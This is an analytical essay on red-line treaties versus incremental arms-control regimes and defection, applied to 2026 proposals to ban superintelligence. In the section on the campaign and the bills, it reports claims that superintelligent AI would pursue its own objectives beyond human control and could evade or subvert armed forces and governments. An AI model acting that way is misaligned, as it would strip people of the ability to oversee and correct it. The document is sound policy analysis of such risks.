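# Single red-line treaties and incremental regimes for dangerous technologies, and the problem of defection

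## The two kinds of treaty and the ways of defecting from them

Governments that fear a technology can restrain it by agreement in two broad ways. They can sign a red-line treaty, which rests on one categorical prohibition, as nearly every state has done with biological weapons. Or they can set up an incremental regime of partial limits, reporting duties and thresholds that they extend or adjust in stages, as Washington and Moscow did for decades with long-range nuclear missiles. Most of the experience with both comes from arms control, but the same choice now arises over advanced AI. The proposed red line there is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive work. The proposed partial limits include caps on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Much of the argument between the two designs concerns defection,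 a party's failure to keep to a restraint it agreed to.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the standard example of a red-line treaty. Its parties promise never to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise hold biological weapons. It has only 15 articles and no expiry date. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), 189 states belong to the treaty, which was the first multilateral agreement to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

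New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) limited the number of strategic offensive arms each side could have. It took effect in 2011 and gave each side seven years to come down to 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It also capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700, and launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800. Each side chose its own mix of forces within those totals. Such limits need counting rules. New START counted the warheads mounted on each deployed missile but counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, so the 1,550 limit did not cover every warhead the bombers could carry. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

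### Form, route and response

In practice, negotiators settle three things more or less independently: whether the limit is categorical or numerical, whether it applies at once or in stages, and whether a breach ends the deal or draws a proportional response. Both red-line treaties and incremental regimes can therefore be strict in some respects and soft in others.

Categorical limits can also depend on quantity. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological agents in types or quantities that no peaceful purpose can justify, so a laboratory may lawfully keep a little anthrax for vaccine work but not a tonne. Numerical treaties can also contain flat bans. New START barred both sides, with narrow exceptions, from basing strategic arms outside their own territory or putting missile-defence interceptors into launchers built for long-range missiles.

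The route to a treaty's goal varies just as much. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons, yet it required states that held them to destroy only 1 per cent of the top category in the first three years and gave them ten years to finish. Successive treaties lowered the ceilings on American and Russian strategic warheads from 6,000 to 2,200 and then to 1,550, according to the Arms Control Association.

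The bans on chemical weapons also show that treaties with the same form of limit can plan very different responses to a breach. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recount that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying it that it would cease to be binding if any country failed to comply. The modern ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention, provides for graduated responses in Article XII. Members can suspend an offender's rights under the convention until it complies, and can recommend collective measures where the damage is serious. They must take grave cases to the United Nations.

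The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for responding to a material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one side of a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty, in whole or in part. If the treaty has more than two parties, all the others must agree before they can terminate it. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty towards the offender alone, and any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are obvious candidates for suspension on that last ground, since one armed violator changes the risk to everyone who has disarmed. The law never requires states to end a treaty because of a breach.

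### Forms of defection

A state that cheats secretly keeps the benefits of membership. It stays in the treaty, denies violating it and hopes that the other members keep restraining themselves. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviewed four decades of agreements and concluded that some states had signed intending to cheat. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-known case of secret violation.

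A state that breaches a treaty openly often offers a legal argument for doing so. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. According to Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Moscow replied that the radar was for watching objects in space, and defined the country's periphery broadly enough to include the site. It later admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

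Gradual encroachment, or salami tactics, is a series of steps each too small to provoke a response, though together they would have provoked one if taken at once. If a treaty allows 1,550 warheads, no state would abandon it because another had 1,551, and the same reasoning applies at 1,552. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past bans and limits by the Washington think tank CNAS, links this danger to vague wording, because some use can grow into widespread use where no clear line separates permitted from forbidden acts. Tolerating a breach can also weaken a state's legal position. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that knows of a breach and carries on as though the treaty were in good order can lose its right to end or suspend the treaty over that breach.

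A state can leave some treaties without breaking any rule. The Biological Weapons Convention and New START both let a party withdraw if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. New START required three months' notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states forgo nuclear weapons, has a similar clause. Iranian lawmakers cited it in spring 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman who called continued membership meaningless but said Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed. A senior lawmaker was still pressing for exit in mid-November, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

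Strictly speaking, a state that never joins a treaty has not defected from it, since a treaty creates no obligations for outsiders without their consent. But its absence can weaken the restraint as much as a defection would. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues point out in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that 111 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Treaty drafters can discourage states from staying out. For example, Roberts notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not sell outsiders certain chemicals that have both industrial and military uses.

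It is hard to judge how much a defection matters from the way a party defects. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft ranks violations by how serious they are. The least serious are missed deadlines, faulty data and honest mistakes by officers in the field. Next are breaches of little substance that the press or a legislature turns into a political problem. The most serious are militarily significant violations, which could upset a regional balance or set off a chain reaction.

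Breakout is a rapid move from compliance, or near-compliance, to possession of the forbidden capability. A country can combine it with withdrawal. Ifft describes this gap in the NPT: a country can build up a legal civilian nuclear programme, leave the treaty, and then make weapons quickly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has yet to enter into force, has a comparable gap by design, because it forbids nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. Such gaps are hard to close because capability alone proves very little. Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry, for example, could make biological weapons. The danger to the other parties depends on how the time from the first visible step to a finished weapon compares with the time they need to respond.

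### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

In everyday speech, "verification" covers several activities. Ifft defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a judgement, made at the political level, on whether a party is meeting it. Enforcement follows, with rewards for compliance or sanctions for non-compliance.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the process in more detail. The treaty's wording defines what compliant forces look like. Satellites, sensors and inspectors collect data, and analysts sort and compare it, usually with some uncertainty remaining. Political leaders then decide whether the result amounts to a violation. If they think it does, they can raise the matter privately, adjust their own forces to offset the other side's gain, or, in the extreme, abandon the treaty. The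 inspectors' role is deliberately limited. According to Ifft, inspection teams under the bilateral nuclear treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation".

No verification system catches every violation. From the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union aimed only to detect militarily significant violations early enough to offset them. Podvig and Woolf quote the American negotiator Paul Nitze, who in 1988 promised the Senate "high confidence, not perfect confidence" in the verification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

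Fred Iklé, who later headed the US arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that a potential violator will discount the risk of being caught unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Roberts summarises his distinction between two kinds of military response. Restorative measures put the injured state back where it would have been without the treaty. They deter weakly, because a violator gains if it goes unnoticed and is no worse off if it is caught. Punitive measures go further, but they require the injured state to accept higher military spending and a sharper arms competition, so a state that threatens them has to convince the other side that it would really accept both.

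### The repeated game

Game theorists model this predicament with the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each choose whether to hold back or to arm. Each does better by arming, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both arm than when both hold back. If they play only once, neither has a reason to hold back. Repeated play can give them one, because a state that arms now may lead the other to arm later.

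The weight a player gives that prospect depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much it values the next round's benefits relative to this round's. At 0.9, a benefit in the next round counts for nine-tenths as much as the same benefit now, and near 0 it hardly counts. A government behaves as though its discount factor were low if it expects to lose a war within months or expects the treaty to collapse anyway.

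Grim trigger, the harshest strategy in this setting, is to cooperate until the first detected violation and never again. A proportional response sets a limited penalty to fit the violation, after which cooperation can resume. Grim trigger makes the threatened loss as large as the relationship allows, but it also makes every mistake as damaging as possible. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of Britain and Germany, which at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German crews strayed off target and accidentally hit central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Neither government had announced a grim trigger, but the outcome was what that strategy would have produced. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations of the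 laws of war by one side almost always brought violations by the other.

In a treaty with many parties, one departure can make staying less attractive for the rest and start an exit cascade, in which each withdrawal makes the next more likely. The mechanism also depends on there being a next round, and a breakout decisive enough to settle the contest would leave the others with nothing to withhold. These elements can be used to work out when a first defection would benefit a party, and the answer differs a good deal from one technology to another.

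### Oversight in 128 agreements

Governments often include none of this machinery in their agreements. At a two-day research sprint in April 2026, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight, using a database maintained by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Under verified compliance, an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states say they are doing. Under demonstrated compliance, states report on themselves and nobody checks. Under consultation, the parties have a way to raise concerns but no binding mechanism. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight.

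Verified agreements also cluster in time. Tefera and colleagues count 17 new ones in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. These counts are rough. The definition of verified compliance requires an independent body, yet the examples include the SALT and START treaties, under which the two powers checked each other; Podvig and Woolf stress that those treaties set up no autonomous organisation. Inspectors also kept working throughout the 2000s under older agreements, which the zero for that decade leaves out. Readers cannot tell from the counts whether agreements without oversight fared any worse. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* listed the centre's own papers introducing the database as still forthcoming.

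*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the sprint, scored the strictness of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access. New START, which set numerical limits, scored 56.84, and the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, scored 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, also a ban, scored 18.82. Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, arguing that two rivals with equal reason and equal ability to demand access wrote stricter rules than large groups of states did. The exact scores depend on the weights the team chose, but the INF result is still good evidence that a categorical limit can be paired with intrusive verification, and that the weakness of the biological ban has some cause other than its form.

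### Where the positions divide

People who favour different designs can agree on nearly all of this vocabulary, but they disagree about how states behave. They dispute whether the first violation of an absolute ban destroys it, because its force came from having no exceptions, or whether the remaining parties can isolate the violator and keep observing the ban. They also dispute whether small violations of a numerical limit grow when they go unpunished, or stay small because neither side wants to lose the agreement.

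It is also unclear whether states comply better with a complete ban than with a numerical limit. Lamberth and Scharre report that complete bans have generally had better compliance in wartime than rules permitting some use. They treat the complicated American and Soviet treaties as an exception, helped by having only two parties and by restricting peacetime building instead of wartime use. A ban on advanced AI would first need a line that inspectors would recognise before a developer crossed it, and it is unclear whether anyone can define one.

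## The case for a single absolute prohibition

Much of the theoretical case for absolute bans comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about how governments keep a war limited. By the late 1950s, engineers had made nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use in battle. Some strategists concluded that these were now just another kind of artillery and needed no special rule. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) agreed that the weapons were physically comparable to artillery but rejected the conclusion. He thought the strategists had analyzed what the weapons do, when the question was where limits come from and why they hold.

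### Why limits hold

Many limits that armies observe have no physical basis. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border was much like the land a hundred miles south of it, yet both sides would have treated a crossing as a grave step. Schelling argued that an invader fears the enemy's response, which depends on what the enemy would seem to concede by doing nothing. There was no other obvious place to stop beyond the border. If Moscow had let a small incursion pass, it would have admitted that all Soviet territory was open to a gradually expanding war.

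A limit of this kind works because each side expects the other to observe it, and knows that the other expects the same. Schelling wrote that "the authority is in the expectations themselves", rather than in the border or weapon they are attached to. Bows and arrows also kill and maim, but everyone expects armies to use them when they are useful. The years of non-use since 1945 had created an expectation that nuclear weapons would not be used, even though governments declared themselves ready to use them.

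Schelling then asked whether a partial limit on nuclear weapons could hold in the same way. The weapons came in a continuous range of sizes, and armies could deliver them by many means against many targets. A government had no better reason to draw the line at one size than at the next. If it chose five kilotons, its enemy might as easily have chosen six. Schelling concluded that limits have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous", partly because such limits make violations easy to spot, and partly because he wanted any crossing to be overt and dramatic, so that whoever crossed would know that both sides might fail to find another limit.

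Schelling proposed a test in which several people, without consulting each other, each write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of use or the countries allowed to use them. They may also write "no limits" or "no nuclear weapons at all". They win a prize only if their answers are identical, whatever the proposal's other merits. Schelling predicted that people who wrote simple, all-or-none limits would find others with the same answer, and that the rest would find few or none. He reported no trial of the exercise and did not say it proved which limits would last. It did give others a way to check whether a limit is "simple" or "obvious", by seeing whether people choose it independently.

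The exercise implies that if people can no longer agree on a complete ban, the next obvious agreement may be to have no limits at all, because that rule is just as simple.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied the argument to poison gas, which the European armies did not use against each other in the Second World War. They could have adopted partial rules, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by defending forces, only in projectiles, or only after a warning. He granted that some of these might have made sense, and that many might have favoured neither side. But "no gas" avoids the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances that "some gas" raises. When each side can only guess which rule the other has in mind, and one failed attempt to settle on a rule may ruin the chance of any, the simplest rule has an advantage over better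 ones. He argued similarly that an army that used a nuclear weapon on a uniquely important bridge would soon find a second target almost as compelling.

Schelling was describing enemies who bargain mostly by their actions. He said that negotiators with enough time and legal help could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Treaty negotiators usually have both, and once a treaty sets a limit of 1,550 warheads, that number is as conspicuous as any border. So his argument doesn't show that numerical treaties are unstable. It applies to treaties most strongly just after a serious breach, when the remaining parties have to work out which commitments still hold, largely by watching each other.

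Supporters of bans also argue that a limit of zero is easier to verify and negotiate. An inspector who finds a single forbidden weapon has found a violation, whereas New START's inspectors needed counting rules and a running total. This advantage is smaller where the forbidden thing has lawful uses, as anthrax does in vaccine research. Negotiators of a ban also don't have to settle how many weapons each side may keep, though they may still disagree over definitions and the timetable for destruction.

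The other advantage of an absolute prohibition is the stigma attached to breaking it. Exceeding a limit of 1,550 warheads by one horrifies nobody, but Schelling expected even people who thought the nuclear distinction sentimental to "catch their breath" at the first warhead used in war. He thought such feelings grew stronger with time. When President Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had used the atom against another for nineteen years, Schelling remarked that the nineteen years were part of the reason. Governments could strengthen the distinction by negotiating a test ban, or weaken it by routinely using nuclear explosives to move earth.

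### What a first breach would destroy

Schelling also warned that the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in a limited war "may disappear with their first use". He found it hard to imagine that the tacit agreement not to use them would be as powerful in the next war. A government that broke the agreement once for some local advantage could not count on its protection afterwards.

Defenders of absolute bans argue that the risk of losing the whole ban, including the protection it gives them, deters states from even small violations. Schelling held that a limit gains authority when neither side is confident of finding another if it fails. By that logic, a ready-made fallback could weaken a ban, because the first violator would have less to lose.

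Critics say the threat of collapse makes the ban brittle. It does little to deter a government that gives little weight to the future, and it doesn't prevent accidents. After a breach, the remaining parties have no second limit to enforce. A ban that nobody can repair has the same weakness as a grim trigger strategy, in which one defection ends cooperation permanently.

Both sides describe the same mechanism, but they disagree about how often states breach a ban despite it and whether the restraint disappears when they do. Schelling wrote only that it "may", though he is sometimes presented as more certain. He also advised any government that used nuclear weapons first to care at least as much about the precedents it was setting as about its original war aims, which assumes that some restraint could survive. The history of the ban on gas offers a test, because states have broken it more than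 once.

### The campaign against superintelligence

In October 2025, scientists and public figures signed an open letter calling for such a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. As the Labour peer Lord Hunt summarises it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, work should stop until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until the public firmly supports it. The prohibition would therefore be complete but not necessarily permanent.

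Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, set out the reasoning in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He argues that international security rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons, but that superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives, and no technical method in sight would let humans stay in control of them. AI capabilities, he adds, are growing much faster than research into controlling them. He concludes that tests before release and export controls are far from enough.

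By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for slower development. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because the companies would still be heading for superintelligence. The American senator Bernie Sanders made the same point in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, his office's announcement of a bill to ban superintelligence. He said that a driver heading for a cliff has to brake, not merely ease off the accelerator.

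Miotti's premises don't fully support his conclusion. A slower pace would reduce the danger if it gave researchers time to learn how to control such systems, and the October 2025 letter accepts that scientists may one day agree that this has been achieved. Slowing down would do nothing only if researchers still couldn't control the systems after the extra time. Miotti's argument is stronger if his objection is that a policy of slowing down has no stopping point. Each new model would be only a little more capable than the last, which is the difficulty Schelling saw in any line drawn on a continuum.

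Schelling's deterrent is also weaker for superintelligence than for gas. He had in mind enemies who would both survive to regret losing a rule. If Miotti is right about extinction, the first completed violation could leave nobody able to respond, and the prospect of the ban collapsing afterwards would add little deterrence. The ban would therefore have to stop developers well before they succeeded.

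### The British and American bills

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it an offence to work towards superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A developer charged with intentional work could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence.

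Much of the draft concerns activities that fall short of superintelligence. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it and how much. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving four "precursor skills", which include hacking and manipulating people. The draft would also forbid work aimed at letting AI systems carry out AI research largely on their own, with the same penalties as for superintelligence. That clause could affect companies immediately. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

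The bill has little prospect of becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were still considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. But *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate scheduled for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which implies that MPs had not debated the bill six days earlier. On 30 November Burnham said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI in 2027. The Straits Times lists control, transparency and independent verification among his principles,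 but not prohibition.

Sanders introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on less capable systems. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

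Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress sits in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

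Even then, a bill would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that an AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The bills now attracting most attention also focus on regulation rather than a ban on superintelligence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, single out three as serious, and all three would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

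### States with nothing to give up

Critics often object that absolute bans attract the states that lose least by them. They cite the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Its supporters answer that it adds to the stigma on the weapons and lets a nuclear-armed state join first and disarm afterwards under an agreed plan. Both answers depend on the treaty eventually influencing governments that have so far rejected it.

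A superintelligence ban would start from a better position in one respect, because states would be giving up something they have not yet built. But some would still give up much more than others. Britain would give up something, since Google DeepMind is based there, but ControlAI's British draft would not cover work done and directed entirely abroad. The American bill would bind more of the leading developers. Its sponsors also want international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, and the British draft calls for a treaty that lets members take measures to induce outsiders to join.

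Miotti and Hunt's more fundamental reply is that no country gains from a system nobody can control. If governments believed that, they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer to hold back as long as the others did, and a ban would mainly have to reassure each government that the others were complying. But a government that expected to control superintelligence would still see a decisive advantage in building it. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing believe superintelligence can be controlled, and a treaty can't settle that for them.

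### Defining superintelligence

"No gas" worked as a rule because soldiers on both sides knew what gas was. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports a British minister telling the House of Lords in January 2026 that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable. The campaign's own texts define the banned systems differently. The British bill covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Sanders's office describes the target of his American bill as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. According to a summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the same bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human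 performance across a broad range of tasks. The choice between "match" and "exceed" could change the date the ban begins to apply by years.

This looks like a failed run of Schelling's exercise, because people who want the same prohibition, drafting in the same months, wrote down different limits. Diplomats could fix that by negotiating a single text. The kind of test these definitions require would be harder to fix. An inspector can recognise a gas shell, but has to infer from experiments whether a system could defeat an army, and the developer can dispute that inference.

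The drafters deal with this by regulating what comes before superintelligence, which brings back the questions of degree that a categorical limit was supposed to avoid. The American pause depends on a number that officials would revise every year, and the British draft depends on whether an expert would consider an improvement in a skill "material". Developers could argue over either, so measurable thresholds would matter even to a regime whose stated aim was a flat ban.

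Some critics deny that a natural line exists. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 reply to Miotti, rejects the idea that AI is approaching a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence and argues that a ban could deprive humanity of useful tools, such as AI that designs vaccines rapidly. If capability rises smoothly, a ban on superintelligence has to set a limit somewhere along a continuum, where Schelling expected limits to be weakest. Miotti's case depends on there being a real break at the point where humans can no longer control the system, and on inspectors being able to tell when a developer is getting close to it.

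## The case for limits built up step by step

Schelling's limits hold because each enemy fears how the other would respond if it crossed them. Many supporters of incremental regimes instead assume that governments mostly intend to keep their promises but sometimes fail to. Chayes and Chayes (1993) gave this view its standard form in *On Compliance*. They argued that treaty breaches usually result from ambiguous wording, a government's lack of means to do what it promised, or social and economic changes it could not control, rather than from a calculated decision to cheat.

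If that is right, punishment is mostly the wrong response. Sanctions will not give a government the money it needs to dismantle its weapons. The "managerial school" that grew up around the Chayeses therefore recommends better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Its members also warn that answering one treaty violation with another hurts every party that has complied, and may start a long exchange of reprisals over something minor.

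Chayes and Chayes thought a treaty needed an acceptable level of compliance, judged by the interests it was meant to protect, rather than strict compliance. That standard suits a numerical limit on warheads, where exceeding the limit by one would matter little, but it is a poor fit for a ban on superintelligence if a single violation could be fatal.

They also claimed, more boldly, that openness deters violations whether or not sanctions follow, because a state expects to gain less from a violation that others are likely to discover. Iklé had argued nearly the opposite, that the risk of detection means little without consequences. Each is right about some violations. Exposure removes much of the value of a secret weapons programme that depends on surprise, but a country that wants more missiles than its rival gains from having them even if everyone knows how many it has.

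The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar shows both the appeal of the managerial approach and its main weakness. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, the two governments argued about it for years, and the treaty survived. But Moscow eventually admitted the violation. A government that breaks a treaty on purpose has reason to offer an innocent explanation, so officials who treat every breach as a misunderstanding will sometimes help a government that is cheating.

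### Starting small

A gradual regime can also offer some protection against cheats, as Schelling himself saw. Suppose two people would each give a million dollars to charity if the other did, but neither trusts the other to pay second. If they split their gifts into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment at a time.

The economist Joel Watson turned this idea into a formal theory, notably in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In his model, two partners choose how much to stake on their relationship over time, and neither knows whether the other wants lasting cooperation or is waiting to exploit it. Watson showed that trustworthy partners can establish cooperation even if they begin very pessimistic about each other, as long as the stakes start low enough.

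As an illustration, suppose a government's partner has a 50% chance of being reliable. Full cooperation with a reliable partner is worth 10, and betrayal at full stakes means a loss of 15. Starting at full stakes has an expected value of 5 minus 7.5, or −2.5, so the government refuses. If it starts with a trial at a tenth of the stakes, betrayal means a loss of only 1.5, and the delay reduces the value of success to, say, 9. The expected value is then 4.5 minus 0.75, or 3.75, so the government accepts.

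An unreliable partner may wait to cheat, although the calculation assumes it will give itself away during the trial. If the gain from betrayal is proportional to the stakes, a cheat with a discount factor of 0.9 does better to wait whenever the stakes are about to grow by more than roughly 11 per cent, as long as it expects its partner to keep cooperating. It may behave perfectly until the stakes stop rising. To expose cheats early, the parties therefore have to raise the stakes slowly, which requires control over how fast they rise. Arms controllers had that control with missile ceilings. It is harder to achieve with AI because, even if the parties accept the same inspections every year, the systems being inspected become more powerful.

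*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), by Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas, gives a different argument for gradualism. In its model, each player knows exactly what the other wants, but neither can take back cooperation it has already given, as when a country has melted down its weapons. If one player defects, the other can respond only by refusing to go further. Cooperation therefore has to come in instalments, so that there is always something left to withhold.

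They also found that where benefits change smoothly, the players stop short of the best outcome however patient they are. Near that outcome, one more step brings almost no joint gain, but the player taking it is still worse off for it, and the little cooperation still to come is too small to make up for the loss. This counts against trying to reach complete disarmament by small irreversible steps. It applies less to a pause in AI development, which a company can end whenever it likes. Companies can still deter each other by threatening to resume, but each also remains tempted to do so.

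### Gradualism in the laboratory

Maoliang Ye, Jie Zheng and colleagues tested the idea with volunteers in *One Step at a Time* (2020). Members of a group repeatedly chose whether to contribute a set amount to a joint project, which paid off only if everyone contributed. The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of three schedules: a high amount from the beginning, a low amount that jumped to the high one after several rounds, or a low amount that rose to the high one in steps. Once at the high amount, the groups that had reached it in steps were more successful than those on either of the other schedules.

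The experiment is good evidence about situations where people doubt each other but have nothing to gain by cheating. No player could profit by holding back while the others contributed, because one refusal ruined the project for everyone, including the person who refused. Miotti and Hunt describe the same situation when they say that no country gains from a system nobody can control. The result is awkward for prohibitionists, because if they are right about the incentives, the laboratory evidence favours approaching their goal by steps. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a government that expects to profit from cheating.

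*Building Trust: The Costs and Benefits of Gradualism* (2021), by Melis Kartal, Wieland Müller and James Tremewan, reintroduces the temptation to defect, using a repeated game in which one player decides how much to entrust to another who may be unreliable. Starting small limits what an unreliable partner can take, but two reliable partners give up gains they could have had in the early rounds. Under a treaty on a dangerous technology, the technology would go largely unrestrained during those rounds.

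### Easy music and shallow treaties

In the best-known attack on the managerial school, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states usually comply with treaties and that enforcement has rarely been a major reason. But they argued that this does not show enforcement is unnecessary, because governments choose which treaties to sign.

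They made the point with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Her count means little unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

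Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because a party gains almost nothing by breaking it. High compliance could therefore mean that states keep their promises without threats, or that they mostly promise to do what they would have done anyway.

To show how depth and punishment are related, they modelled two states that would each set a tariff of 100 per cent if they had no treaty. Cutting tariffs is a prisoner's dilemma for them. A state that cheats enjoys one good period, and then the other suspends the treaty for some number of periods. The treaty holds if

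G ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × B

where G is the extra gain from cheating for one period, B is what the treaty is worth to a state in each period it operates, T is the length of the punishment and δ is the discount factor. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. Two periods of punishment then cost the cheat about 1.85 times B, and punishment without end costs it 19 times B.

As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Holding the two states to a cut of 5 per cent requires the threat of a two-period suspension. Longer suspensions support deeper cuts, but each additional period adds less than the one before, and even permanent suspension, known as the grim trigger, supports a cut of at most 37.19 per cent.

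The exact figures come from a hypothetical tariff war and should not be applied to warheads or computing power. The general pattern matters more, and it is a serious problem for a regime that is supposed to deepen over time. Ten years of compliance with loose limits shows that the parties will keep a promise that is easy to keep, but not what they will do when compliance becomes harder. Penalties therefore have to grow with the restrictions. If diplomats put off enforcement because nobody needs it yet, they will need it just when the parties have most reason to refuse it.

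This does little to support outright bans, however. The argument concerns depth, and a ban on something a government badly wants is as deep as a treaty can be from the day it takes effect. In the tariff model, a complete ban on tariffs would fail at once. A ban does better only where most parties did not much want what it forbids.

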